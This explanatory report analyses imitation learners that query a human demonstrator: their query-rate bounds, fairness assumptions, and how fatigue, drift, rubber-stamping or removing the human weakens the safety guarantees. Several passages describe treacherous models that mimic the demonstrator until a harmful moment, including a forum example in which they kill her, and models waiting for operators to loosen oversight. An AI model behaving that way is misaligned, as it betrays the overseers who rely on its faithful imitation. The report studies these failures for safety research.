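# The cost of keeping a human on call for an AI imitator, and whether such a system can compete

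## How an imitator that calls on its demonstrator works

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns a task by copying the choices of someone who already does it, the demonstrator. Usually the demonstrator supplies examples, the imitator trains on them, and its developers then release it to act alone. A less common arrangement keeps the demonstrator on call. At each step, the imitator either acts as it predicts the demonstrator would or leaves the choice to the demonstrator. A step left to the demonstrator is called a query, and the query rate is the share of steps that are queries.

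The appeal of an imitator is safety. A system built to maximise a score may do so in ways no person would have chosen, whereas a faithful copy of a careful person should do roughly what that person would do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject the main published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. But a copy is faithful only in situations that resemble what it has learned from, so it makes sense for it to hand doubtful cases back to a person. Somebody must then be available for as long as the system runs. The mathematics mostly doesn't address what that costs, or whether a system that pays for it can compete with one that acts alone.

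*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the fullest mathematical treatment of the design. Earlier theory had assumed a world that restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. The paper drops that assumption. Its example is a sales representative who deals with clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulator could anticipate everything a client might want. In such a world a single early mistake can change everything that follows, so the imitator has to be careful from its first step. It has no separate training phase, so it starts out ignorant, queries the demonstrator a great deal, and gradually takes over.

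### The algorithm

The imitator starts with a collection of models of the demonstrator. Given everything that has happened so far, each model assigns a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next. The collection can be infinite, as long as its members could in principle be listed. One option in the paper is the set of all programs that run in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. Before any data arrive, the imitator gives each model a positive probability of being correct, and these probabilities add up to one. Much of what follows depends on the correct model's starting probability, which this report calls simply the "prior weight".

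When the demonstrator answers a query, the imitator updates the weights of its models by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the demonstrator's action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. When the imitator acts by itself, it leaves the weights unchanged, because its own choices are not evidence about the demonstrator and counting them would let it confirm its own guesses.

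Next the imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is between zero and one. A small α keeps many models, including improbable ones.

In the last step, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to each action, and takes the action with that probability. These minimum probabilities add up to one when the kept models agree, so the imitator always acts. If the models disagree, the sum is less than one, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

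Suppose an AI imitates a clerk who either approves or refuses each refund request. The imitator has two models of the clerk, each with a prior weight of one half.

| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lower of the two | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The imitator approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1, and queries the clerk with probability 0.3. If model A is correct, the request ends in refusal with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with 0.10 if the clerk had handled it alone. Refusals are therefore too frequent by a factor of only 1.3, which is one plus the query probability, and the whole safety argument is based on this limit.

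When the clerk answers a query, an approval multiplies the odds in favour of model A by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. With α at 0.05, model B drops out of the kept set once the odds pass 19 to 1. Eight approvals in a row are enough for that. If one of the first eight answers is a refusal and all the others are approvals, it takes twelve answers, which bring the odds to about 22 to 1. Only model A then remains, its probabilities add up to one, and the queries stop. Until then, the imitator queries on about three steps in ten, so collecting twelve answers takes about 40 steps.

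In the same example, setting α too high can make the imitator discard the correct model. If α is 0.25 and the clerk's first answer is a refusal, which happens one time in ten, the weight of model A falls to 0.2 and the imitator discards it, although it is correct. Only model B remains, so there is no disagreement to trigger a query. The imitator never queries again, never learns of its error, and permanently refuses 40 per cent of requests. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of ever losing the correct model in this way is at most α divided by its prior weight. They therefore advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below that weight. The designers have to estimate the weight themselves, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on how to do so.

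### The travel agency

In the paper's one simulation, the demonstrator handles client relations at an expensive travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client needs a restaurant for the night, she gives the team that finds one a yes or no on four points: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. Because clients like variety, she chooses each answer at random. The probability of a yes is one third, two thirds or one, depending on the client and the point. With twelve such probabilities, there are 3 to the power 12, or 531,441, possible demonstrators, and the imitator holds a model of each.

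In the simulation, a client notices a problem and quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommended restaurant lacks one.

Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator twenty times with α set at 10⁻¹⁴, using a different random seed for each run of 32,768 steps. It queried the demonstrator 487 times on average (±53), and no client quit. That is 1.5 per cent of all steps, but this figure understates how much the imitator relied on the demonstrator, because on most steps no client wants anything and every model correctly predicts that the demonstrator does nothing. By the frequencies the paper gives, a client appears on three steps in eight, or about 12,300 times in a run, so the demonstrator made about 4 per cent of the decisions that involved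 a client.

The imitator queried the demonstrator more often early in the run. The paper prints the imitator's beliefs at step 1,000 of one run, and the weights imply that the demonstrator had by then answered exactly 44 requests for the second client. On average, that client would have made about 62 requests by that step, so she was still deciding about seven in ten of its cases. The printout also shows how cautious the rule is. For one combination of instructions, the correct model gave a probability of 0.22, but the imitator used only 0.11 because a rival model gave that lower figure. The evidence against the rival was already about four million to one, but with α at 10⁻¹⁴ that was not enough to exclude it.

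The simulation is only modest evidence. It shows that the method runs, and that it can work with few queries when the demonstrator is a short list of fixed numbers and the simulation is set up so that the correct list is among the candidates. The 4 per cent query rate for restaurant preferences can't be used to estimate the rate for a job that nobody could describe in twelve numbers.

### How often the imitator must ask

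For the general case there is a theorem. Write θₜ for the probability of a query at step t, |A| for the number of available actions and w for the prior weight. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\right]\;\le\;|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The cubes of the query probability, summed over all steps, have a finite expected total, so the query probability must shrink towards zero. The cube comes from the way the imitator learns. Cohen and colleagues first prove a new theorem that, in Bayesian prediction, the squared disagreement among the top models has a finite expected total. But the theorem covers only the data that the learner sees, and the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which adds one more factor of the query probability.

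If the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite sum, queries become rarer over time but may never stop, so the demonstrator may have to stay on call indefinitely. Suppose the query probability at step t is 1/√t. The cubes add up to less than three, yet the demonstrator can expect about 2,000 calls in the first million steps and ten times as many in the first hundred million. In the worst case the theorem allows, the number of queries grows as t to the power 2/3, so a run a thousand times longer brings a hundred times as many queries, and the query rate falls only by a factor of ten.

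The constant on the right-hand side is enormous. If all 531,441 models in the travel agency start with equal weight, the theorem allows about 6 × 10¹⁹ queries in a run of 32,768 steps, whereas the simulation needed 487. A bound is uninformative while it exceeds the number of steps, as this one would until the run had lasted some 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. The tiny α is only part of the reason. Raising it to a hundredth of the prior weight, which still limits the risk of losing the correct model to 1 per cent, gives a bound of about 3 × 10¹³ queries. Because α has to stay below the prior weight, the right-hand side in effect grows with the fourth power of 1/w, a dependence that Cohen and colleagues themselves call disappointing. They suggest softening it by letting the demonstrator make the first N decisions, so that the correct model has gained weight before the analysis begins. That may well work,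 but it moves the demonstrator's labour to the start rather than removing it.

It is disputed whether better proofs could tighten the bounds on the number of queries. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post announcing the result, the researchers wrote that they thought the bounds could be made much tighter. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a case in which better proofs would not help. Suppose there are N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one wrong model errs and the rest predict correctly. The imitator cannot tell the dangerous decision from the harmless ones, so it must query the demonstrator on all N. If the models have equal prior weights, the correct one has weight 1/N, so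 the number of queries is at least one divided by that weight. Christiano put the prior weight of a realistic model of a person below 2 to the power −10¹⁴.

Cohen accepted the arithmetic but called the situation "preposterous" as a picture of the real world. An ordinary observation, such as a paragraph of text, would rule out perhaps half of the wrong models. As long as that continues, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so even Christiano's figure would lead to far fewer queries. Christiano replied that if this is what keeps the number of queries low, the theorem should include it. He also doubted that it would last, because the models that survive longest will be those that match the demonstrator except at a few well-chosen harmful moments, and ordinary observations do not rule those out.

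Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a different rule for demonstrators who never act at random. It needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries, where ε is an upper bound on the total prior weight of the harmful models and δ is a lower bound on the prior weight of the correct one. Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for such demonstrators, but he thought the ratio ε/δ might easily be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure it. Cohen's position is the more plausible one for the early part of an imitator's operation, and the simulation supports it. Christiano's concern is about the later part, for which there is no evidence.

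Later theory also finds that queries become rarer, under different assumptions. Plaut and colleagues, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), proved that without restrictions on the human (here called a mentor), any algorithm either queries on a fixed share of steps forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The query rate goes to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard methods can learn and if what the system learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025), added that an algorithm of this kind also earns nearly as much average reward per step as the mentor would. Their mentor, unlike the travel agent, always does the same thing in the same situation. Neither this work nor the earlier theory gives a number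 that an employer could use to plan a shift.

### The safety result

Querying the demonstrator limits the risk of disasters. If an event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it stays unlikely with the imitator acting instead. This result requires the correct model to be in the collection and to remain in the kept set. It also requires fairness, the paper's term for the condition that neither the world nor the demonstrator behaves differently depending on which past actions were the imitator's.

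As long as the correct model is in the kept set, the lowest probability that any kept model gives an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own probability for it. Once queries are included, the overall probability of an action is at most the demonstrator's multiplied by one plus the query probability. These factors multiply over a long run, but each approaches one as the query probability shrinks. If the demonstrator would never take an action, its minimum is zero and the imitator never takes it either, which is why the client who insists on Michelin stars was served well from the first day.

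The guarantee is much weaker for events that are rare but possible, because it contains the same constant as the query bound. With the travel agency's numbers, the theorem restricts only events whose probability under the demonstrator is below e to the power −6 × 10¹⁹, which is less likely than any disaster people insure against. The result matters because it proves that such a guarantee can exist in a world without restarts, and because it firmly restricts things the demonstrator would never do. Tight control over one-in-a-million accidents would need far better bounds.

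There is also no full-scale version to test. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose the same imitator as a restraint on more ambitious systems in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, but they describe it as intractable, with no known way to approximate it well. They say a group of separately trained models could stand in for the kept set, but hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every serious possibility. They also concede that the continuing need for human oversight "may be a significant drawback".

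### What the simulation leaves out

How significant this is depends on factors the simulation leaves out. The simulated travel agent replies within the same step, so no client waits while she finishes another call or reads up on the case. She stays equally alert however long she goes between queries. Her twelve probabilities stay the same for all 32,768 steps, although a real agent's judgement might shift over such a period, especially because she would be making so few of the decisions. Every answer reflects what she thinks the client wants, whereas a real agent might make a hurried guess to clear the screen. Nobody pays her for the 487 answers or for staying within reach during the 11,800 other client decisions.

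## What the safety proof assumes about the person who answers

The proof makes weaker assumptions about the demonstrator than the simulation does. It allows her behaviour to shift from hour to hour, but part of it requires fairness, a condition that fails if her behaviour depends on how often the imitator has called her.

Cohen and colleagues mark each past action 1 if the demonstrator chose it and 0 if the imitator did. The list of these markers is the query record. An environment is fair if the probability of the next observation, given all past actions and observations, does not depend on the record up to and including the current step. A demonstrator is fair if the probabilities of her next action do not depend on the record of earlier steps. Roughly, they write, a fair environment and a fair demonstrator "do not have access to the imitator's internals". Fairness matters because people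 run an imitator so that events go as they would have gone with the demonstrator, and that cannot happen if the world reacts differently to the same action depending on who took it.

The paper does not discuss how real people and workplaces might violate the definition. The analysis below applies the paper's formulas to cases it leaves out. Inferences and worked figures without a named source are original to this report and have not been reviewed externally.

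### Which theorems need fairness

| Theorem | What it establishes | Needs fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 1, query bound | The cubes of the query probabilities have a finite expected sum | No |
| 2, retention | The correct model stays in the kept set with probability at least 1 − α/w | No |
| 3, convergence | As long as the correct model is kept, the imitator's action probabilities approach the demonstrator's | No |
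| 4, divergence | Over t steps, the gap between events under the imitator and events under the demonstrator grows no faster than t to the power 2/3 | Yes |
| 5, unlikely events | An event that is unlikely enough with the demonstrator acting stays unlikely with the imitator acting | Yes |

The query bound, retention and convergence all concern a single run. They compare what the imitator does at a given step with what the demonstrator would do at that step after the same history. A model of the demonstrator may take the whole history as its input, including the record of queries. So if a person behaves differently when the imitator seldom calls her, the imitator can learn that pattern like any other.

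The divergence and unlikely-event theorems compare a run in which the demonstrator chose every action with one in which the imitator chose most of them. The proof connects the two runs by multiplying the single-step limits of 1 + θ, where θ is the query probability. But each limit applies to the demonstrator as she is in the imitator's run. The product applies to the run in which she chose every action only if she and the world around her would have behaved identically in both.

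Suppose a dispatcher sends an ambulance to the wrong address once in a million calls when she handles all of them, and once in a thousand when she handles one in a hundred. An imitator can learn to query her less and less, as the query bound requires, while its error rate settles at her current one in a thousand. Wrong addresses are then a thousand times as common as they were without the system. This is consistent with the theorems, because the two that would have ruled it out no longer apply.

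When the two fairness-dependent theorems do apply, they are usefully one-sided. Cohen and colleagues note that there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause, but none that only the imitator would. The imitator may therefore fail to reproduce some of the demonstrator's rarer good ideas, but it does not cause disasters that she would not.

### While the answer is on its way

In the paper's formalism, the demonstrator's choice arrives within the step. A real person has a response time, the interval from the query to a usable answer, which includes the time she needs to understand the situation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idealisation. It describes the person as an oracle in the sense of computability theory, a black box that the machine may consult, whose answer replaces the question on the tape "instantly". It separately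 lists ways such systems fail in practice, including delayed notification and too little time to react.

Delay makes the environment unfair whenever circumstances change before the human answers. Say a client asks for a price at noon. The imitator could quote one immediately, or it could query the sales representative, who quotes the same price at four, after the client has bought elsewhere. The action is the same in both cases, but the likely next observation depends on who acted. The definition therefore needs to include the current step.

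One way to make the environment formally fair is to divide time into minutes and count "nothing yet" as an action the representative takes until she is ready. The environment then responds only to what happens each minute. But a representative who had handled the client from the start would not need those idle minutes, so her probability of doing nothing depends on the query record. This makes the demonstrator unfair instead of the environment.

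A second way does work. The designers could delay the imitator's own actions, drawing each delay from the same distribution as the representative's, so that nobody outside could tell the two apart. This restores fairness, but it makes the imitator as slow on every step as the person is on the few she answers. That may be tolerable for email, but it would defeat the purpose for a vehicle.

Even a short delay that hardly matters at any one step could weaken the guarantee over a long job. The paper has no theorem for nearly fair environments, but its method shows what one would look like. If the identity of whoever acts can change the probability of an observation by a factor of at most 1 + δ, the limit for each step becomes (1 + θ)(1 + δ). The query probability shrinks over time, but nothing makes δ shrink. If δ is 0.1%, the extra factors multiply to about 10¹⁴ over the 32,768 steps of the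 travel agency simulation. That is the worst case, in which every small effect makes the same disaster more likely. Real delays would mostly cancel out or have no effect. But ruling out the worst case would take an argument about the particular job, and the proof was attractive because it needed no such argument.

Participants in the online discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* saw parts of this problem. Kosoy sketched a different query rule, explicitly assuming that querying instead of acting can never make a safe course of action unsafe, but added that people should question this assumption. One commenter also pointed out that "user takes action a" and "AI takes action a" are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. Delay is the most ordinary difference, but there are others. If a client can tell from the style of a message that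 a program wrote it, and then bargains harder, that also makes the environment unfair.

### Tiredness and loss of touch

Whether a tired demonstrator is fair depends on what tires her. The clearest case of the unfair kind comes from research on learning to defer, in which a program classifies each case itself or passes it to an expert. Most of that research treats the expert's accuracy as constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let it vary with a workload counter ρ:

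$$\rho_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\rho_t+1 & \text{if the human takes case } t\\ \rho_t & \text{if the AI takes it}\end{cases}$$

The expert's accuracy depends on the number of queries so far in the session. It rises briefly while the expert warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. The count resets between sessions to represent a night's sleep. The expert is simulated, so the curve is a modelling choice based on earlier psychology, not a new measurement. Fairness rules out behaviour that depends on the number of queries so far, as this expert's does.

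In one example curve, the expert starts at 80 per cent accuracy, peaks at 95 per cent and declines towards 50. By the formula, in a session of 100 cases, an expert who has done every case is about 51 per cent accurate on the last one, while an expert who has done only four is about 94 per cent accurate. This kind of unfairness therefore favours the imitator. The human is exhausted in the run where she does everything, so calling her less should give better results than the comparison requires. The unlikely-event theorem still doesn't apply, but that does little harm in this case.

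The opposite effect is more worrying. Long gaps between calls may dull the demonstrator's attention or leave her without the context she needs, though experiments would have to show how much. By the convergence theorem, the imitator's behaviour approaches what the demonstrator would do if it called her now, given the actual record so far. To the extent that rare calls make her perform worse, the imitator therefore comes to reproduce that worse performance, lapses included, even on the steps it handles by itself.

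The designers can't avoid this problem by excluding models that depend on the query record. If the real demonstrator depends on that record, the collection would then lack the correct model, which all five theorems require, and there would be no proof that the imitator comes to resemble anyone. Including those models keeps the proof, but the person the imitator provably comes to resemble is out of touch.

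Fairness allows a demonstrator to tire as time passes, because her policy may change with the length of the history as long as it does not depend on who acted. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) simulates an expert of this type, whose accuracy depends on where a case falls in the sequence, whoever dealt with the earlier cases. All five theorems still hold for such a demonstrator, but she sets a lower standard for the imitator. The unlikely-event theorem compares the imitator with a demonstrator who has acted at every step since the start. If the run lasts a week and she tires with the time elapsed, the standard at the end of the week is a person who has not slept. The theorem offers no protection against mistakes that are common in such a person, because they are not unlikely events.

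Several people can share the work on a rota, because the proof does not require the demonstrator to be one individual. If their shifts are fixed, they count as a single policy that changes with the time of day. If an employer instead sends people home early after a night with many calls, the staffing depends on the query record, and so do the answers.

Chiodo and colleagues defend treating a human as a fixed function. They allow the person to be exhausted, to learn, to change her mind or to choose her morals each morning by tossing a coin. "Fixed" means only that the developer has at most a very weak influence on her answers and has to design around whatever they turn out to be. That is enough for their purpose, which is to classify systems by how they consult people, but not for the imitator, because its designers do have an influence. By choosing α they choose how often the imitator calls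 her, and if that changes how she answers, she is no longer fixed from their point of view.

### A demonstrator who changes

Drift is a lasting change in how the demonstrator would answer the same question. For example, the travel agent might come to think that fewer clients want a Michelin star. If the change comes with time, or from events that would have happened anyway, all five theorems cover it as long as the collection contains a model of a person who changes in that way. The paper's broad collection, all programs that run in linear time, contains many such models, but they take longer to write down, so they start with lower prior weights.

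The paper's proofs include a limit on the expected number of queries in the first t steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\theta_k\right]\;\le\; t^{2/3}\,|A|^{1/3}\,\alpha^{-1}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)^{1/3}$$

If the prior weight w falls, the designers have to lower α in proportion, and the right-hand side then grows as w to the power −4/3. Each extra bit of description halves w and multiplies the limit by 2 to the power 4/3, or about 2.5. (The inequality is the paper's, but the factor per bit is not.)

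In the travel agency, suppose the agent may change her tastes once, at any of the 32,768 steps, to any of the 531,441 possible lists. Specifying the step takes 15 bits, which multiplies the limit by about a million. Specifying the new list takes another 19 bits, which brings the combined factor to about 4.5 × 10¹³. If all combinations of original list, step and new list are equally likely, the correct one has a prior weight of about 10⁻¹⁶. The retention theorem gives no guarantee when α exceeds that weight, so the α of 10⁻¹⁴ that looked cautious in the simulation would now be too high.

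These are limits, not forecasts, but models of changing people also undermine Cohen's argument that ordinary observations quickly eliminate wrong models. Until step 20,000, a model in which the agent changes her mind at that step makes the same predictions as a model in which she never does, so no earlier observation can separate them. Cohen and colleagues describe this pattern as an extreme case. If many models nearly agree with the correct one and each departs from it at a different step, the correct model gains weight only very slowly. Christiano was concerned with models that predict correctly until a harmful moment, but a collection that allows for honest changes of mind at unknown times has the same structure.

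The refund clerk approves 90 per cent of requests under model A and 60 per cent under model B. Suppose the imitator has settled on A but keeps a third model, under which the clerk switches from A to B today. The kept models give different predictions for today, so the imitator queries with probability 0.3. To be as likely to detect a switch tomorrow, it must also keep a model under which the clerk switches tomorrow, and it will query with probability 0.3 that day too. It can detect a change only on a step where it might query, so watching for change takes the same number of queries whether or not any change occurs.

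If the imitator has dropped those models, it doesn't detect the change. Suppose new management makes the clerk stricter, and she would now refuse 40 per cent of requests. Every model the imitator kept still predicts her old behaviour, so it never queries her and gets no answers to correct the weights. It goes on approving 90 per cent. Starting from even odds between the old behaviour and the new, about ten of her answers would normally move the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the new, but under this rule the imitator never requests them. A few queries made at random, whatever the models predict, would get some of these answers but take some of her time.

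This does not contradict the theorems, which exclude it with high probability if the correct changing model is in the collection and α is well below that model's weight. But designers who estimate the weight by assuming that the person stays the same will set α too high for someone who changes. They cannot detect the mistake from the system's behaviour, because an imitator that has missed a change behaves just like one that has finished learning.

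Missing a change in the clerk's behaviour can be beneficial. An imitator that carries on as she used to helps her employer if she has grown careless, but does harm if the law has changed. The two cases are the same in the mathematics, because the demonstrator's current behaviour is by definition the thing to copy.

The situation is a little better in learning to defer, because the expert's answers can be checked against a correct label. Mou and colleagues built a program that uses whether the expert's most recent answer was right as an input when deciding whether to defer. In tests with simulated experts on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed the standard method, which ignores time. But the program still receives the expert's result only on cases it defers, and in between it carries forward the last one. If that result came from a bad spell and the program stops deferring,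 it has no way to observe her recovery. It can only predict one from patterns of decline and recovery in its training data, which included the expert's result on every case.

A more drastic example of change comes from the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where a commenter imagined ten billion equally weighted models with α set at one in ten thousand, so that the correct model would probably not be in the kept set. All the kept models are treacherous, and at the same moment they all output the action that kills the demonstrator. Because the demonstrator is dead, every later query returns the null action, and the imitator gradually learns to do nothing. Formally, it has converged on a demonstrator whose policy all along was to be killed and then do nothing. A reply pointed out that with α low enough, the correct model would have been in the kept set and forced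 a query before that action. Still, the example shows how little the mathematics requires of a demonstrator. A similar problem arises in ordinary use if a query times out and the software logs the silence as "no action", because the imitator then treats it as evidence that a careful person would have done nothing.

### When the demonstrator approves a suggestion

The algorithm does not show the demonstrator what the imitator would have done. A working product very likely would, because approving a proposal is quicker than composing an answer. The demonstrator could then rubber-stamp the proposal, accepting it without judging it.

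A little arithmetic shows what it could cost. Suppose the suggestions are bad one time in 1,000 and the demonstrator's own choices are bad one time in 100,000. If she accepts 90 per cent of suggestions unread and decides the rest herself, the share of bad answers is

$$0.9\times\frac{1}{1000}+0.1\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}\approx\frac{9}{10{,}000}$$

This is 90 times her own rate. To stay within twice her own rate, she could accept only about one suggestion in a hundred unread. The three inputs are illustrative, and experiments would have to measure how often people actually accept suggestions unread. The first figure is, if anything, generous, because the imitator queries her where its models disagree, and its suggestions there should be worse than its average action.

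Rubber-stamping breaks fairness almost by definition. A suggestion depends on the models' weights, which depend on which past actions the demonstrator chose. An answer that follows the suggestion therefore depends on the query record, and showing her the suggestion plainly gives her access to the imitator's internals. While the correct model of her unaided judgement is in the kept set, the imitator takes a bad action by itself no more often than she would, so the damage comes through the queries. With the figures above, the limit on bad actions at a single step rises from 1 + θ times her own rate to about 1 + 90θ times, where θ is the query probability. The multiple is 28 instead of 1.3 when θ is 0.3, and 1.9 instead of 1.01 when θ is 0.01, so the harm is greatest early on, when queries are frequent.

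Every accepted suggestion enters the record as the demonstrator's own choice, so rubber-stamping affects later steps too. It lets the imitator's guesses count as evidence for themselves, which the update rule was meant to prevent.

Suppose the clerk is model B and would refuse 40 per cent of requests if she judged them all herself. The screen always suggests approval, the more likely answer under both models, and she accepts nine in ten suggestions without reading the request. Her recorded approval rate is therefore 96 per cent. If she had judged every request, the odds would have moved towards B. With 96 per cent approvals, they move towards A and typically pass 19 to 1 after about nine answers. With α at 0.05, the imitator then discards model B, the correct model, and stops asking her. From then on it refuses 10 per cent of requests, although she would have refused 40 per cent.

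Neither the retention theorem nor the convergence theorem rules this out. Both concern the policy that actually produced the answers, which here is the policy of a clerk who mostly says yes. Neither of the two models describes her, so the collection doesn't meet the condition that it contain the correct model. With a larger collection, the imitator might find a model that fits her exactly, but it would then copy a person who approves what a machine proposes.

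Counting queries wouldn't reveal the problem either. Chiodo and colleagues call a query "real" if different answers would lead the machine to different possible outputs, and they argue that systems with many real queries have the greatest potential for safety. Every query to the rubber-stamping clerk passes this test, because a refusal would have changed the result. The test concerns what the machine does with an answer, and they list automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, separately as a failure of the human component.

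### Taking the human away

An operator who finds the demonstrator expensive might stop calling her. The imitator then has to reassign the probability it had reserved for queries. The obvious way is to divide each action's probability by 1 − θ so that the probabilities add up to one again.

If the kept set contains the correct model, the imitator's rescaled probability for an action is at most 1/(1 − θ) times the demonstrator's. This follows directly from the paper's inequality, although the paper does not consider the case.

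| Query probability θ | Limit with the human, 1 + θ | Limit without her, 1/(1 − θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| 0.90 | 1.90 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |

With the human on call, no action is more than twice as probable at any step as it would be if she were in charge, however uncertain the imitator is. Without her, that ratio has no limit. The difference her presence makes grows from negligible when the models nearly agree to very large when they hardly agree at all.

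Suppose an imitator that drives a car has two models of the driver at a difficult junction. Under the first, she brakes with probability 0.99, and under the second, she turns the wheel with probability 0.99. Under both, she accelerates with probability 0.01. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which is zero for braking and turning and 0.01 for accelerating, and it queries the driver with the remaining probability of 0.99. With the driver on call, the car accelerates about 2 per cent of the time. If the operator removes her and rescales the imitator's action probabilities to sum to 1, the car accelerates every time, because accelerating is the only action that has a nonzero probability under both models. If the query probability θ is 1, the models have no action in common, so rescaling is impossible.

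A low average query rate does not rule out such steps, so an operator who looks only at the monthly rate could miss them. Take 1,000 steps on which the imitator queries 1.5 per cent of the time on average, the same rate as in the travel agency. If the queries are spread evenly, with θ at 0.015 throughout, the limits multiply to about 3 million with the human and 4 million without her, so removing her makes little difference. If they are concentrated, with θ at 0.99 on fifteen steps and close to zero on the rest, the limits multiply to about 30,000 with her and 10³⁰ without.

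In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a defender of the result explained that queries become infrequent but still occur at the moment when a harmful model departs from the correct one. If that is right, the few calls that remain late in a run are the most valuable, although they look like the easiest to cut on a cost sheet.

The query bound holds only on average over possible runs. In the proof of the unlikely-event theorem, Cohen and colleagues point out that an unlikely bad event could belong to a run in which querying goes on far longer than expected, and they had to accept a much weaker theorem to allow for this. So a demonstrator with enough free time for a typical month may still be overloaded in the month when the bad event could happen. Whenever she can't take a query, the effect is the same as if the operator had removed her for that step.

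Instead of rescaling, the imitator could follow its highest-ranked model, but then there is no limit, since that model may be wrong and may favour an action the demonstrator would never take. It could also stop and do nothing, which is harmless for a refund request but dangerous on a motorway. Christiano raised the possibility that many systems built this way might all stop at the same moment.

The operator could also keep the demonstrator and raise α, so that the imitator drops rival models sooner and calls her less. A participant in the discussion foresaw this too, describing treacherous models that hold back in the hope that "the operators quietly increase alpha after the billionth query". By the paper's formulas, raising α tenfold lowers the limit on expected queries tenfold and raises the permitted chance of losing the correct model tenfold. The operator would notice only the fewer queries,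 because once the correct model is gone, the remaining models may no longer disagree in the cases where the imitator should query the demonstrator.

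## Experiments on attention and readiness in people who are rarely called

The formulas treat a demonstrator as either on call or absent. A real demonstrator can be at her desk but unready to answer well, and how likely that is depends on whether her job is to watch or to wait. Watching means following the imitator's work and stepping in when she sees something wrong, while waiting leaves her free to do other things until the imitator queries her.

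The classic experiments study people who are keeping watch, while the demonstrator in Cohen and colleagues' design only has to wait, because the imitator raises the query and a loud enough tone will get the demonstrator's attention. The experiments still apply in part. An imitator that has discarded the correct model can act wrongly without querying anyone, and then only a person who is watching will notice. When a query does arrive, the demonstrator has to spot whatever is unusual about the case, which is a search for something rare.

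### Keeping watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals as a flight went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he designed a test that used a clock.

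Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes participants watching a six-inch pointer that moved one step every second around a plain white surface. About a dozen times in every 20 or 30 minutes (accounts differ), the pointer skipped a step, which they had to report. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low, but those who rested recovered completely. Shalev calls the fall drastic, while the chapter puts it at about 10 per cent, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists now call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

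Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 later studies together. For stationary signals, the decline in detection was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals, which he attributed to tired eyes. He also thought the data were poor because few experimenters had measured how many signals their participants could detect when fresh, so the exact decline was unknown.

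People can miss more signals because they have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. If H is the share of signals a person reports, F is the share of non-signals she wrongly reports, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve, then her sensitivity is

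$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

When hits and false alarms both fall, d′ can stay the same. In that case, the observer can still tell signals from noise as well as before but has become more reluctant to report a signal.

Researchers still disagree about whether people miss more signals over time because they become less sensitive to them or more reluctant to report them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of the dispute. The largest analysis it describes is a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, by an average of 0.71 times the square root of the error variance, which is a fairly large effect. Thomson and colleagues later objected that most participants make almost no false alarms, so growing reluctance can show up only as fewer hits, which lowers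 the calculated sensitivity.

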